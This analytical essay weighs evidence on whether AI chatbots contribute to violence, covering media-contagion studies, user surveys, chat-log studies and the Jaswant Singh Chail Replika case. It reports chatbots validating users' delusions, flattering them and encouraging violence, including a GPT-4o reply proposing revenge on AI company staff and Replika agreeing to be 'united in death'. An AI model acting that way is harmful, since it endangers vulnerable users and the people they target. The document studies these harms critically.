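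The estimates also depend heavily on which list of shootings researchers use. Boyd and Molyneux (2021) applied a more flexible model to four American lists in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*.

| List | Shootings | New shootings triggered by each | Of those, within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
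| Gun Violence Archive | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Boyd and Molyneux conclude that contagion exists and lasts longer than Towers and colleagues thought. But their model assumes a constant baseline, which they acknowledge may be too simple for the Mother Jones list, where 40 per cent of the shootings came in the last five years. The model may therefore count a gradual increase in shootings as slow contagion. Bridge and Romer disagreed about *13 Reasons Why* for much the same reason.

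A better test would change the amount of news coverage without changing anything else. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, used deadly disasters around the world for this, because such disasters leave less time for shootings on the evening news. They found that more coverage of shootings on one national programme led to more shootings over the next four to ten days. The estimate is valid only if disasters affect American shooters solely by displacing that coverage. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, review a conflicting study by Fox and colleagues, which found that public mass shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has no detectable short-term effect on shootings.

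Diouane and Silver call the evidence for this kind of contagion mixed, which seems fair. It may stay mixed because there are so few cases to study. By their definition, the United States had only 200 public mass shootings in 58 years. They estimate that each attack whose perpetrator survives triggers 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator dies at the scene, but the interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.81.

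These findings don't rule out imitation by individual shooters. Some attackers name an earlier killer as their model, and Diouane and Silver cite research in which nearly 80 per cent of such copycats attacked more than a year after that killer, with an average gap of about eight years. Tests that look for clusters within two weeks would miss almost all of them. Mohiyeddini cites research in which a minority of prisoners said they had attempted a crime they had seen depicted, and they had usually taken technique from it.

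### Which designs would work for chatbots

The laboratory experiment is the easiest to adapt. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that argues back, then measure what they believe or how angry they are, as they already do in experiments on persuasion. But changing what people think, or how they feel for an hour, need not make them more violent overall, so laboratory results aren't enough. Violent films seem to make viewers more aggressive in the laboratory, yet the film study found that assaults fell when more people watched them.

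Chatbot research has no good counterpart to radio reception, because a phone signal brings the whole internet. It also has no good counterpart to a film release or a famous shooting, because chatbot users don't all get the same words on the same day. Chatbot outages are too short to reveal an effect on killings. If chatbots led to 60 additional killings a year in the United States, a day-long national outage would prevent an average of about one sixth of a killing, in a country with more than 40 homicides a day.

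A company could learn more by releasing a new version of its chatbot to randomly chosen users first, which would vary the replies while everyone still had a chatbot. With the invented rates of 5 and 4 killings per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about seven million users in each group, which a large company has, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the new version prevented a tenth as many killings, they would need more than 600 million in each group. The company would also have to match its users to homicide records and keep millions of people for a year on a version it believed was more dangerous. A realistic trial would have to measure something more common, such as threats or a growing conviction that a particular person is an enemy, and the objection to the laboratory studies would then apply to it too.

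Researchers could also use chat records to compare people with themselves. Among users who later committed an assault, they could check whether the assaults came soon after unusually long or agreeable conversations more often than expected from those users' other weeks. This would rule out explanations based on differences between people that stay the same over time, such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing temper. It wouldn't rule out an illness that got worse during those same weeks and caused both the long conversations and the assault.

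## What studies of chatbot users show

If 40 per cent of adults used a chatbot every week, 20,000 people killed someone in a given year, and chatbots had no effect on killing, about 8,000 of the killers would still be weekly users. These numbers are illustrative, but realistic ones would also produce a large overlap by chance.

Very recent or very frequent chatbot use is limited evidence that a chatbot contributed to a violent act, because many young adults use chatbots that way. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of the whole sample, 89 per cent had used generative AI at some point, 30 per cent had used a chatbot that same day, and 12 per cent used one several times a day. People who fill in online surveys for money probably use chatbots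 more than most, but if young killers had the same habits as this sample, three in ten would have talked to a chatbot on the day of the killing.

Evidence of an effect would have to come from finding more chatbot users among killers than expected. If 10,000 of the 20,000 killers used chatbots, instead of the expected 8,000, users would be killing at 1.5 times the rate of non-users. Researchers would have to check a representative sample of killers for chatbot use, including those whose cases nobody has connected with AI.

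*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles that linked a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot, covering 36 alleged cases. Because the articles were selected for that link, they can't show whether such crises are more common among chatbot users than among other people. The evidence was also thin. Of the 61 articles whose sources the researchers could classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical records.

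### What OpenAI has counted

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, Gizmodo reported. With 800 million weekly users, those rates amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Platformer reported a third rate, also 0.15 per cent, for users who seemed unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no rate for violent intent.

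Rates this low are easy to get wrong. If only 0.02 per cent of users really showed signs of psychosis, and OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 of the others, the company would report 0.07 per cent. The method would also miss people who hid their symptoms. The rates can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people with psychosis presumably use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else.

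If the figure for psychosis applied to the 8,000 killers who would be using chatbots anyway, about six of them would show signs of psychosis to a chatbot in the week before the killing. If psychosis were ten times as common among killers as among other users, for reasons unconnected with chatbots, the number would be 56. So we should expect some killers to have confided their delusions to a chatbot shortly before the killing, whether or not chatbots ever make violence more likely.

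OpenAI published a count of more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline to compare it with, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the count depends on how its staff apply that standard and how many conversations they review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up. A higher count next quarter could mean that more users were dangerous, or just that OpenAI had hired more reviewers.

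Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. For judging whether ChatGPT contributes to violence, the most helpful data would be how many users express violent thoughts, how ChatGPT replies to them, and how many of them later hurt someone. More referral counts would add little.

### How chatbots answered violent thoughts

The best evidence on chatbots' replies comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied the conversations of 19 users who, by their own or their relatives' account, had suffered psychologically from using a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, the model blamed in the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The researchers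 left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

The researchers drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing violent thoughts or discouraging violence. There were too many messages to read by hand, so they had one of Google's Gemini models score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, and counted only high scores. Because violent thoughts were a sensitive category, two of the researchers also read all 133 user messages that Gemini had put in it, and agreed with Gemini on 82 of them.

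Moore and colleagues then checked what the chatbot did within the next three messages. It acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6 per cent of cases, encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3 per cent, and discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her if he still wanted to.

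The paper gives the rate of encouragement as 33 per cent in most places but 17 per cent in one passage. The 17 is almost certainly a slip, because it matches the rate for discouragement. The online summary by Moore and colleagues gives 33.3 per cent for encouragement and 16.7 per cent for discouragement.

Even the correct figure is uncertain. Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four of the 82 violent messages each, so those two may account for much of the result. The researchers also checked the chatbot's messages less thoroughly than the users'. Human raters reviewed ten messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence and ten it had labelled as discouraging it, and they agreed with three labels in each group. If Gemini was wrong that often throughout, the true rates would be nearer 10 per cent for encouragement and 5 per cent for discouragement. Gemini may have been more accurate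 just after a user had openly talked of killing, when there was less doubt about what the reply meant.

Across all the logs, Gemini flagged 690 messages in which the chatbot discouraged violence and 179 in which it encouraged it. These totals are compatible with the other result because the researchers counted discouragement even when the user had not clearly expressed a wish to hurt anyone. The 16.7 per cent is therefore not the rate at which chatbots argue against violence in general. According to Futurism, Moore called the exchanges about suicide and violence "edge cases" within the group, though "obviously concerning" ones.

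The study by Moore and colleagues is still good evidence that a widely used chatbot sometimes encouraged deluded people in violent thoughts. It can't show what the encouragement did to them, because it had no comparison group whose chatbots had argued back and didn't measure whether users became violent. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Interviews have a similar limit. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people about what such a spiral was like, but all nine had volunteered because they believed they had been through one.

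Other chatbots may also reply differently from GPT-4o. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, had a language model play 30 invented characters in conversations with six chatbots. When the characters had delusions, fewer than 5 per cent of the replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed them. For the four other models, which anyone can download and run, the share ranged from 41 to 61 per cent. The conversations were only 16 turns long and no real person took part, so the study measures what chatbots write but not how people react to it. The differences between models are still a reason not to treat "chatbot use" as a single exposure.

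### 185 accounts of harm

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of 185 accounts sent to the same support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts clearly described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

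Five accounts described harm to other people, and four described a suicide. The count of five is uncertain because the raters agreed less about harm to others than about anything else they coded. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A third rater settled the disagreements.

Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection", not evidence of causality or of how common such harm is. A signal is like a cluster of reports that a new drug has given people a rash. It gives researchers a reason to investigate, but the reports come from people who already suspect the drug. Nobody had verified the diagnoses or events in the chatbot accounts. About a third of the people had a previous mental illness, and the accounts of 45 per cent suggested a first episode of a new one. Heavy chatbot use during a first episode could be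 a cause of the episode or a result of it.

Selection bias could hide harm as well as exaggerate it. People who are still deluded may not think anything is wrong, those in prison are unlikely to fill in a web form, and those who have died cannot. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives and others than in accounts by users. The figure of five cases of harm to others out of 185 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often deluded users become violent.

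In most of the 86 accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes but add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The survey's timing could also have contributed, since it opened in August 2025 and people may be more inclined to report something recent.

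An update, a rollback or the retirement of a model could make a useful natural experiment. Each happens on a known date and changes the replies that millions of people get, while they still have a chatbot to use. The dates in these accounts are too few and too imprecise for such a study. If an update caused harm, new cases should rise within days or weeks of its release and fall once the company withdraws it, with no such change among users of other companies' chatbots. Researchers could look for that pattern in weekly hospital admissions for psychosis, which are recorded whether or not anyone blames a chatbot. They would need to know which patients used which model, and they would struggle to separate the effects of two changes made in the same month, such as more flattery and a longer memory.

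### Which came first

In *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, Hudon and Pagé (2026) read 29 decisions by Quebec courts and tribunals about people with psychosis, all of whom had delusions involving AI or similar technology. They compared cases in which AI was at the centre of the delusion with cases in which it was a minor part. Despite its title, the study did not directly measure the link between chatbots and violence.

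The person had been violent toward others in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central, and in 8 of the other 14. Hudon and Pagé give an *odds ratio* of 2.91, which compares the odds of violence (violent cases divided by non-violent ones) in the two groups. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 13.45, so the data are consistent with the odds of violence being much higher, the same or modestly lower in the cases where AI was central.

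A clearer result wouldn't have told us much about chatbots, because the study didn't measure whether anyone used one. A man can believe that an AI controls his thoughts without ever having talked to one. Conversely, the delusions that ChatGPT allegedly endorsed in the Connecticut case were about Soelberg's mother rather than AI. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because one reason for classing AI as central was that the person used it to justify their behaviour, and someone who has attacked another person has more to justify.

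Buck and Maheux's survey is more useful because it measures the most important confounder. The 952 young adults surveyed completed a standard questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis. A high score isn't a diagnosis, but people with high scores are more likely to receive one after a full examination. People who had never used generative AI scored about the same as those who had. But among users, 22 per cent of those with high scores used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of those with low scores (odds ratio 2.56, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83).

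That difference could create a misleading link between chatbot use and violence. In the survey, 47 per cent of people who used chatbots several times a day had high scores for psychosis risk, compared with 26 per cent of less frequent users. If young people with high scores were four times as likely as the rest to commit a serious assault (an invented figure), the frequent users would be about 1.4 times as likely as the others to commit one, even if chatbots had no effect.

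The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, reports the same problem in most research on young users. It describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxious and depressed adolescents tended to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

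This supports the companies' argument that heavy use is a symptom, at least for anxiety and depression. Applying it to psychosis would be a stretch, because a chatbot that agrees with a depressed teenager's gloomy remarks may have quite different effects from one that agrees with a man's belief in a plot. The review's closest result to violence is a single study in which children who used generative AI were more aggressive. That study, too, measured use and aggression at the same time, and aggressive children may simply spend more time alone with a screen.

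### Experiments on what people are told

An experiment can settle which came first, because the researchers decide who gets which replies. Myra Cheng and colleagues published the most relevant one in *Science* in 2026. According to the summary in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026), sycophantic replies made people more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else. Nagata and colleagues also report that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI had effects of this kind.

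This experiment is good evidence for one step in the plaintiffs' argument, that a chatbot's agreement can harden a person's view of a quarrel. It also varies the chatbot's replies, which bereaved families usually complain about. Bockting and colleagues also report that people liked and trusted the sycophantic version, so outside an experiment, the people most exposed to flattery may be those who keep going back for it.

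Other trials suggest that chatbots can also help people. Moore and colleagues cite one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Clinicians checked all of that chatbot's messages, as Bockting and colleagues note, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which adolescents took more risks when a computer-generated character encouraged them to, and fewer when it discouraged them.

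None of these experiments measured violence, for the same ethical and statistical reasons that limit experiments on violent media. Researchers instead measured milder outcomes, such as whether a person felt like apologising, soon after the conversation.

Many people refuse to apologise after a quarrel and almost none of them kill anyone, so a drop in willingness to apologise might have no effect on killings. But it might matter a great deal for the few people who are already close to violence, and an average over ordinary volunteers would hide that effect. An experiment with one conversation also can't show whether the effect fades by the next morning or builds up over months.

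### How many people a study would need

Without an experiment on violence, researchers could still count killings among users and non-users. Suppose that 5 in 100,000 non-users kill someone in a year, and that chatbots raise this to 6 in 100,000. For an outcome this rare, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.00005 and 0.00006. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if chatbots had no effect, researchers would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives a sample size of about 8.6 million people per group.

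This is because killings are so rare. In groups of that size, we would expect about 431 killings among the non-users and 517 among the users, a difference of 86, but chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 31. In a group the size of Buck and Maheux's sample, at a rate of 5 per 100,000 people a year, we would expect one killing every 21 years.

Averaging over different kinds of conversation makes an effect even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot confirms the suspicions of a tenth of its users, which doubles their risk from 5 to 10 per 100,000, and the other users are unaffected. The average risk among all users rises only to 5.5 per 100,000, and researchers would need 33 million people per group to detect the increase. If they could identify the affected tenth from chat records and compare them with similar people, they would need about 470,000 per group.

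A more feasible design starts from the killings. If 40 per cent of adults use chatbots and users kill at 1.2 times the rate of non-users (the same increase from 5 to 6), then users should make up 44.4 per cent of killers. Researchers who knew the 40 per cent figure accurately could detect that excess with about 960 killers. They would have to establish whether each killer used a chatbot, which is possible using phones or company records.

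Confounding would then be the main obstacle. In the example based on Buck and Maheux's survey, a difference in psychosis risk alone produced a ratio of 1.36, which is larger than the 1.2 this study would be designed to detect. Including more killers would make the ratio more precise but would not remove the bias. A better study would compare people with psychosis who killed someone with people who were just as ill, held similar beliefs and used chatbots as much, but hurt no one. If the killers' chatbots had agreed with their delusions much more often in the months before the killings, differences in illness or hours of use would be a less likely explanation.

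## Tracing one attacker's path to violence

Investigators of a single attack often have a dated record of what the attacker read, said and did, but they have no comparison group. Terrorism researchers have long used such records to infer what led someone to violence. They study *radicalization*, the process by which someone comes to support or commit violence for a cause.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a timeline. For an attacker, it would cover their circumstances and contacts, what they read and watched, what they told other people, and how they prepared. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes the TRAP-18, a checklist that has terms for some of these things. "Pathway" behaviour is researching, planning or preparing an attack. "Fixation" is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause while the rest of someone's life deteriorates.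 "Leakage" is telling a third party about an intent to harm a target. Few studies have tested such tools. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) searched 10,859 records and found only 20 that qualified.

Confiding in a chatbot may not count as leakage. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses a broader term, "leaking", but requires that people who might disapprove could observe the behaviour in time to intervene. A message to a chatbot meets that condition only if a company employee or a relative might read it in time. The message's date matters more than its label for questions about cause, because a confession shows that the intention already existed when it was sent.

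The absence of leakage proves very little. Robert Bowers, who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, posted on the social network Gab in the week before the attack. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, only his last post, made about a minute beforehand, revealed an intent to harm.

### Where the record comes from

Attackers' own accounts are valuable but unreliable. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) describes interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, who thought the media had influenced other people but not themselves. An attacker facing trial, by contrast, is tempted to exaggerate an influence that might reduce the blame.

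Official files have different gaps. UK Government researchers used prison assessments to study the internet's role in radicalization. They warned that the reports varied in length and detail, and that information could be missing because the reports were written for another purpose. The files also covered only convicted people.

Studies of attackers alone don't show how often other people seek out or come across extremist material, so that base rate has to come from surveys. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* cites a survey in which 6.8 per cent of a British sample had ever sought violent extremist material online. In a Belgian survey, about half of the teenagers and young adults had come across radicalizing material by accident, so accidental exposure would be much less informative to an investigator than a deliberate search.

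Studying only completed attacks adds another bias. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found significantly more leakage in the averted cases, presumably because leaks help people stop attacks. Such studies may also under-represent online radicalization. GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022), a report from a research network on extremism and technology, found that 12 per cent of people radicalized online completed their attacks, compared with 29 per cent of those radicalized mostly offline.

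### How media exposure ranks

Two reviews published by the Campbell Collaboration compare media exposure with other risk factors. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies. It separated radical attitudes from radical behaviour, meaning involvement in political violence, because fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical attitudes ever commit such violence. The 2022 media review by Wolfowicz and colleagues covered 53 studies, four of them experiments.

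This table combines selected results from both. A correlation of 0 means no association with radical behaviour, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | 0.63 |
| Being male | 0.39 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 |
| Criminal record | 0.35 |
| Online contact with extremists | 0.31 |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.30 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 |
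| Active engagement with radical content online | 0.28 |
| Low self-control | 0.28 |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.23 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.19 |
| Mental health problems | 0.16 |

Active engagement with radical content is therefore about as closely associated with violence as low self-control is. Radical attitudes correlated about equally with active (0.22) and passive (0.24) exposure, but both correlations ranked only about halfway down the list of known factors. Television viewing had almost no correlation with radical attitudes (0.01).

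These correlations don't show that the content made anyone violent. Most of the studies measured exposure and radicalization at the same time, and Wolfowicz and colleagues accept that radical people may seek out radical content at least as much as the content radicalizes them. One study that followed people over time and controlled for their earlier beliefs found no relationship between exposure and later attitudes. The 0.23 figure for passive exposure also combines studies with different results. Those comparing terrorists with other people found 0.13, while those relying on self-reported violence found 0.32, though chance could explain the gap.

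The experiments avoid the problem of which came first, but their average effect on attitudes was only 0.08 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.19). Only one used explicitly extremist material, a propaganda video about six minutes long. The others used material such as news stories and film clips.

The searches for both reviews ended in 2020, before today's chatbots existed. It's not clear which row of the table a chatbot would belong in, since its replies are media content but can feel like contact with a person. Contact may matter, since GNET found that online propaganda without any known social interaction accounted for only 2 per cent of cases. An investigator can use the rankings to decide what else to look for in an attacker's life, such as a lost job or a violent friend, but not to determine which of those things mattered.

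### Four tests for a single case

*Process tracing* means testing a causal claim about one case against the traces that each rival explanation would leave. Collier describes four tests, and Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, explains their strength in terms of probability. What matters is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The calculation is simple if we express probabilities as odds:

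odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In Bennett's example of a "smoking gun" test, a claim starts with a 40 per cent chance of being true. Investigators would find the evidence 20 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so finding the evidence raises the odds from 40:60 to 160:60, a probability of 73 per cent. Not finding it lowers the probability only to 36 per cent. The figures for the other three tests below are invented.

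| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes, if found | 40% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 44% | 35% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 51% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 4 | 73% | 36% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 93% | 3% |

Owen, the invented builder who killed his former partner Reed, can illustrate all four. Suppose he used the chatbot much more in April than in March. That is a *straw in the wind*, because we would expect it whether the chatbot was deepening his suspicions or he was becoming ill for some other reason.

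A *hoop test* is one that a true claim should nearly always pass. If the chatbot led Owen to decide to kill Reed, their conversations must have begun before he decided. They began in February, so a January message telling his brother about the decision would almost rule the claim out, though it might have been an empty threat. Without such a message, the claim remains possible, but so do many others. Even if the decision came first, the chatbot could still have strengthened it.

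A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. In a chatbot case, it could be a distinctive part of the plan or belief that appeared first in the model's output and in no other source. A detail the chatbot made up can serve this purpose. Suppose the chatbot told Owen that Reed had bribed a surveyor called Hallam, no such surveyor exists, and Owen named Hallam in his last note. Owen almost certainly got that belief from the chatbot, but he might have killed Reed without it. A chatbot could also easily influence someone without leaving such clear evidence.

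A *doubly decisive* test strongly supports a claim that passes and nearly eliminates one that fails. Suppose a new version of the chatbot spent two weeks in April telling Owen that his evidence against Reed was weak. If he stopped preparing, then started again when the old version returned, and nothing else in his life had changed, that would be very strong evidence that the chatbot influenced him. If he kept preparing anyway, it would be hard to maintain that the chatbot's agreement was driving him.

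Single tests this strong are rare, so investigators usually have to combine weaker ones. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability from 40 to 84 per cent. But fifty flattering replies from one chatbot all reflect the same tendency to flatter, so they don't count as fifty independent pieces of evidence. Bennett also shows how to check an expert's confidence. An expert who moves from 40 to 95 per cent certainty must think the evidence is just over 28 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and it is fair to ask them why.

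### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and surrendered. For much of that month he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He pleaded guilty, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. The following dates come from *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

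| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan, by his own later account |
| February to April | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
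| 11 December | Sarai tells him that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 21 December | He records a video announcing the killing |
| 22 December | Sarai reassures him about acting earlier than planned, and he books a train to Windsor |
| 24 December | Sarai says it would never let him die, but agrees that they will be united in death |

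The claim that the chatbot gave Chail the idea fails the hoop test, because he bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Even by his shortest account, he planned the attack for two or three months, so he started before he began talking to Sarai. The judge was sure that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic. Chail's journal is poor evidence of when he formed the plan, because he wrote in it that he would "remove the parts of me lying", and one psychiatrist thought he had altered it to make the plan look older.

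Two of the three psychiatrists thought Sarai might still have strengthened Chail's resolve. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, said his loneliness, depression and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, said the chatbot's supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce the defendant's intentions". Their agreement is more persuasive because they disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, though both were interpreting the same conversations.

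The encouraging replies are weak evidence that the app strengthened his resolve, because a companion app designed to be supportive would probably have encouraged him whether or not it made any difference. Suppose we would expect such replies 95 per cent of the time if they strengthened his resolve and 80 per cent if they didn't. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.2, which only slightly favours the claim that they did.

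His reactions to particular replies are more informative. Six days after Sarai told him that his purpose was to live, he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Since a reply against the plan had so little visible effect, it's harder to believe that replies in favour had a large effect, unless he listened only to what he wanted to hear. He did book his train on the day Sarai reassured him about going early, but he had already recorded the video.

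Chail told Dr Brown that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. That is the best evidence that the app added to his motivation. However, he also said he had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that she and the app were the same person, so he might have expected to join her after death even without Replika.

Chail's journal mentions Sarai saying that his target would be at a castle, whereas in September he had been searching for Sandringham, a country house. If dated messages showed that the chatbot suggested a castle before he did, it may have influenced where he went. But Hilliard doesn't date the suggestion, and Chail could have learned the royal family's Christmas plans from the news. Even if the chatbot did influence his choice of place, that would not show that he would have stayed at home without it.

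The app may also have mattered as a confidant. The New Daily (2023) reported that Chail had told only Sarai about his mission. His sister might have stopped him if he had told her instead, but there is little sign that he would have, since he wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone else.

The judge did accept that Sarai's words had affected what Chail did, but by leading him to stop. He wrote that Chail remembered being told that his purpose was to live, "and so he abandoned his plan". Chail gave this explanation in a police interview two months later. It matches a distinctive phrase that Sarai had used, but it fits badly with what he said at the time. He sent out his video only four minutes before surrendering, and later that day he told a nurse that his purpose was to kill the Queen. He said much the same in hospital the next day. A company that cited this case as a life saved by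 a chatbot would be relying on the attacker's own account, which it would probably reject if he had blamed the chatbot.

The judge sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. He found that Chail had become psychotic sometime between September and Christmas Day, but that his responsibility was still significant because his illness had not produced the idea of killing the Queen. He said Chail was deluded in believing that he was talking to an angel through the app. He recorded what the psychiatrists had said about encouragement, but did not decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without it.

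### Could any story be made to fit?

An investigator who knows how a case ended can almost always find a path to that outcome. Chail's lawyers could have told a coherent story about a lonely teenager whose AI girlfriend encouraged him to kill. Replika's maker could have told another, about a man with an old obsession who happened to download an app. The prosecutors of Andrea Yates also had a coherent story, but it involved a television episode that turned out not to exist.

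Process tracers reply that investigators need more than a story. They should write down the rival explanations, preferably before reading the chat logs, and judge every piece of evidence under each one. Bennett points out that evidence that fits a claim can still make it less likely if it fits a rival better. Chail's belief that Sarai was an angel fits the claim that the chatbot made him delusional. But he said he had been interacting with angels since primary school, so the belief fits an older problem at least as well.

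More than one rival explanation can be true. In Bennett's example, a person with both a cold and an allergy may sneeze because of either or both. An illness and a chatbot could likewise both contribute to an attack, so investigators should list the combination as a separate explanation. Otherwise they may wrongly count every sign of illness as evidence that the chatbot didn't contribute.

This reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection. The true explanation may not be on the list, and the probabilities are often guesses. In 2014 Bennett knew of no full study that had put explicit numbers on them, and some researchers thought that doing so would give a false sense of precision. Different guesses can change the result considerably. If the probability that a companion chatbot would encourage Chail, given that its encouragement made no difference, were 30 per cent instead of 80 per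 cent, the likelihood ratio would be 3.2 instead of 1.2.

Writing the numbers down at least shows where people disagree and lets them check some of the numbers. Bennett mentions a study in which a panel of trained researchers, instead of one investigator, estimated the likelihood ratios. The panel could work without knowing how the case ended. Investigators may not need to guess the numbers for the chatbot's replies, because the company could look up how often the same model encouraged other users who announced a violent plan and never acted on it.

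## Clinical judgement of cause in a single patient

Doctors often have to judge whether a drug harmed a particular patient. Like investigators of a single attack, they have a timeline of events but no comparison group. But doctors can usually stop the drug and see whether the patient improves.

The best-known checklist for this is the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. It has ten questions, and "don't know" scores 0.

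| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports conclusively linked the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
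| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as a "probable" one, 1 to 4 as a "possible" one, and 0 or less as a "doubtful" one. A reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again earns more points than one that improves when the patient stops taking it, because many illnesses clear up by themselves and a coincidence is less likely to happen twice.

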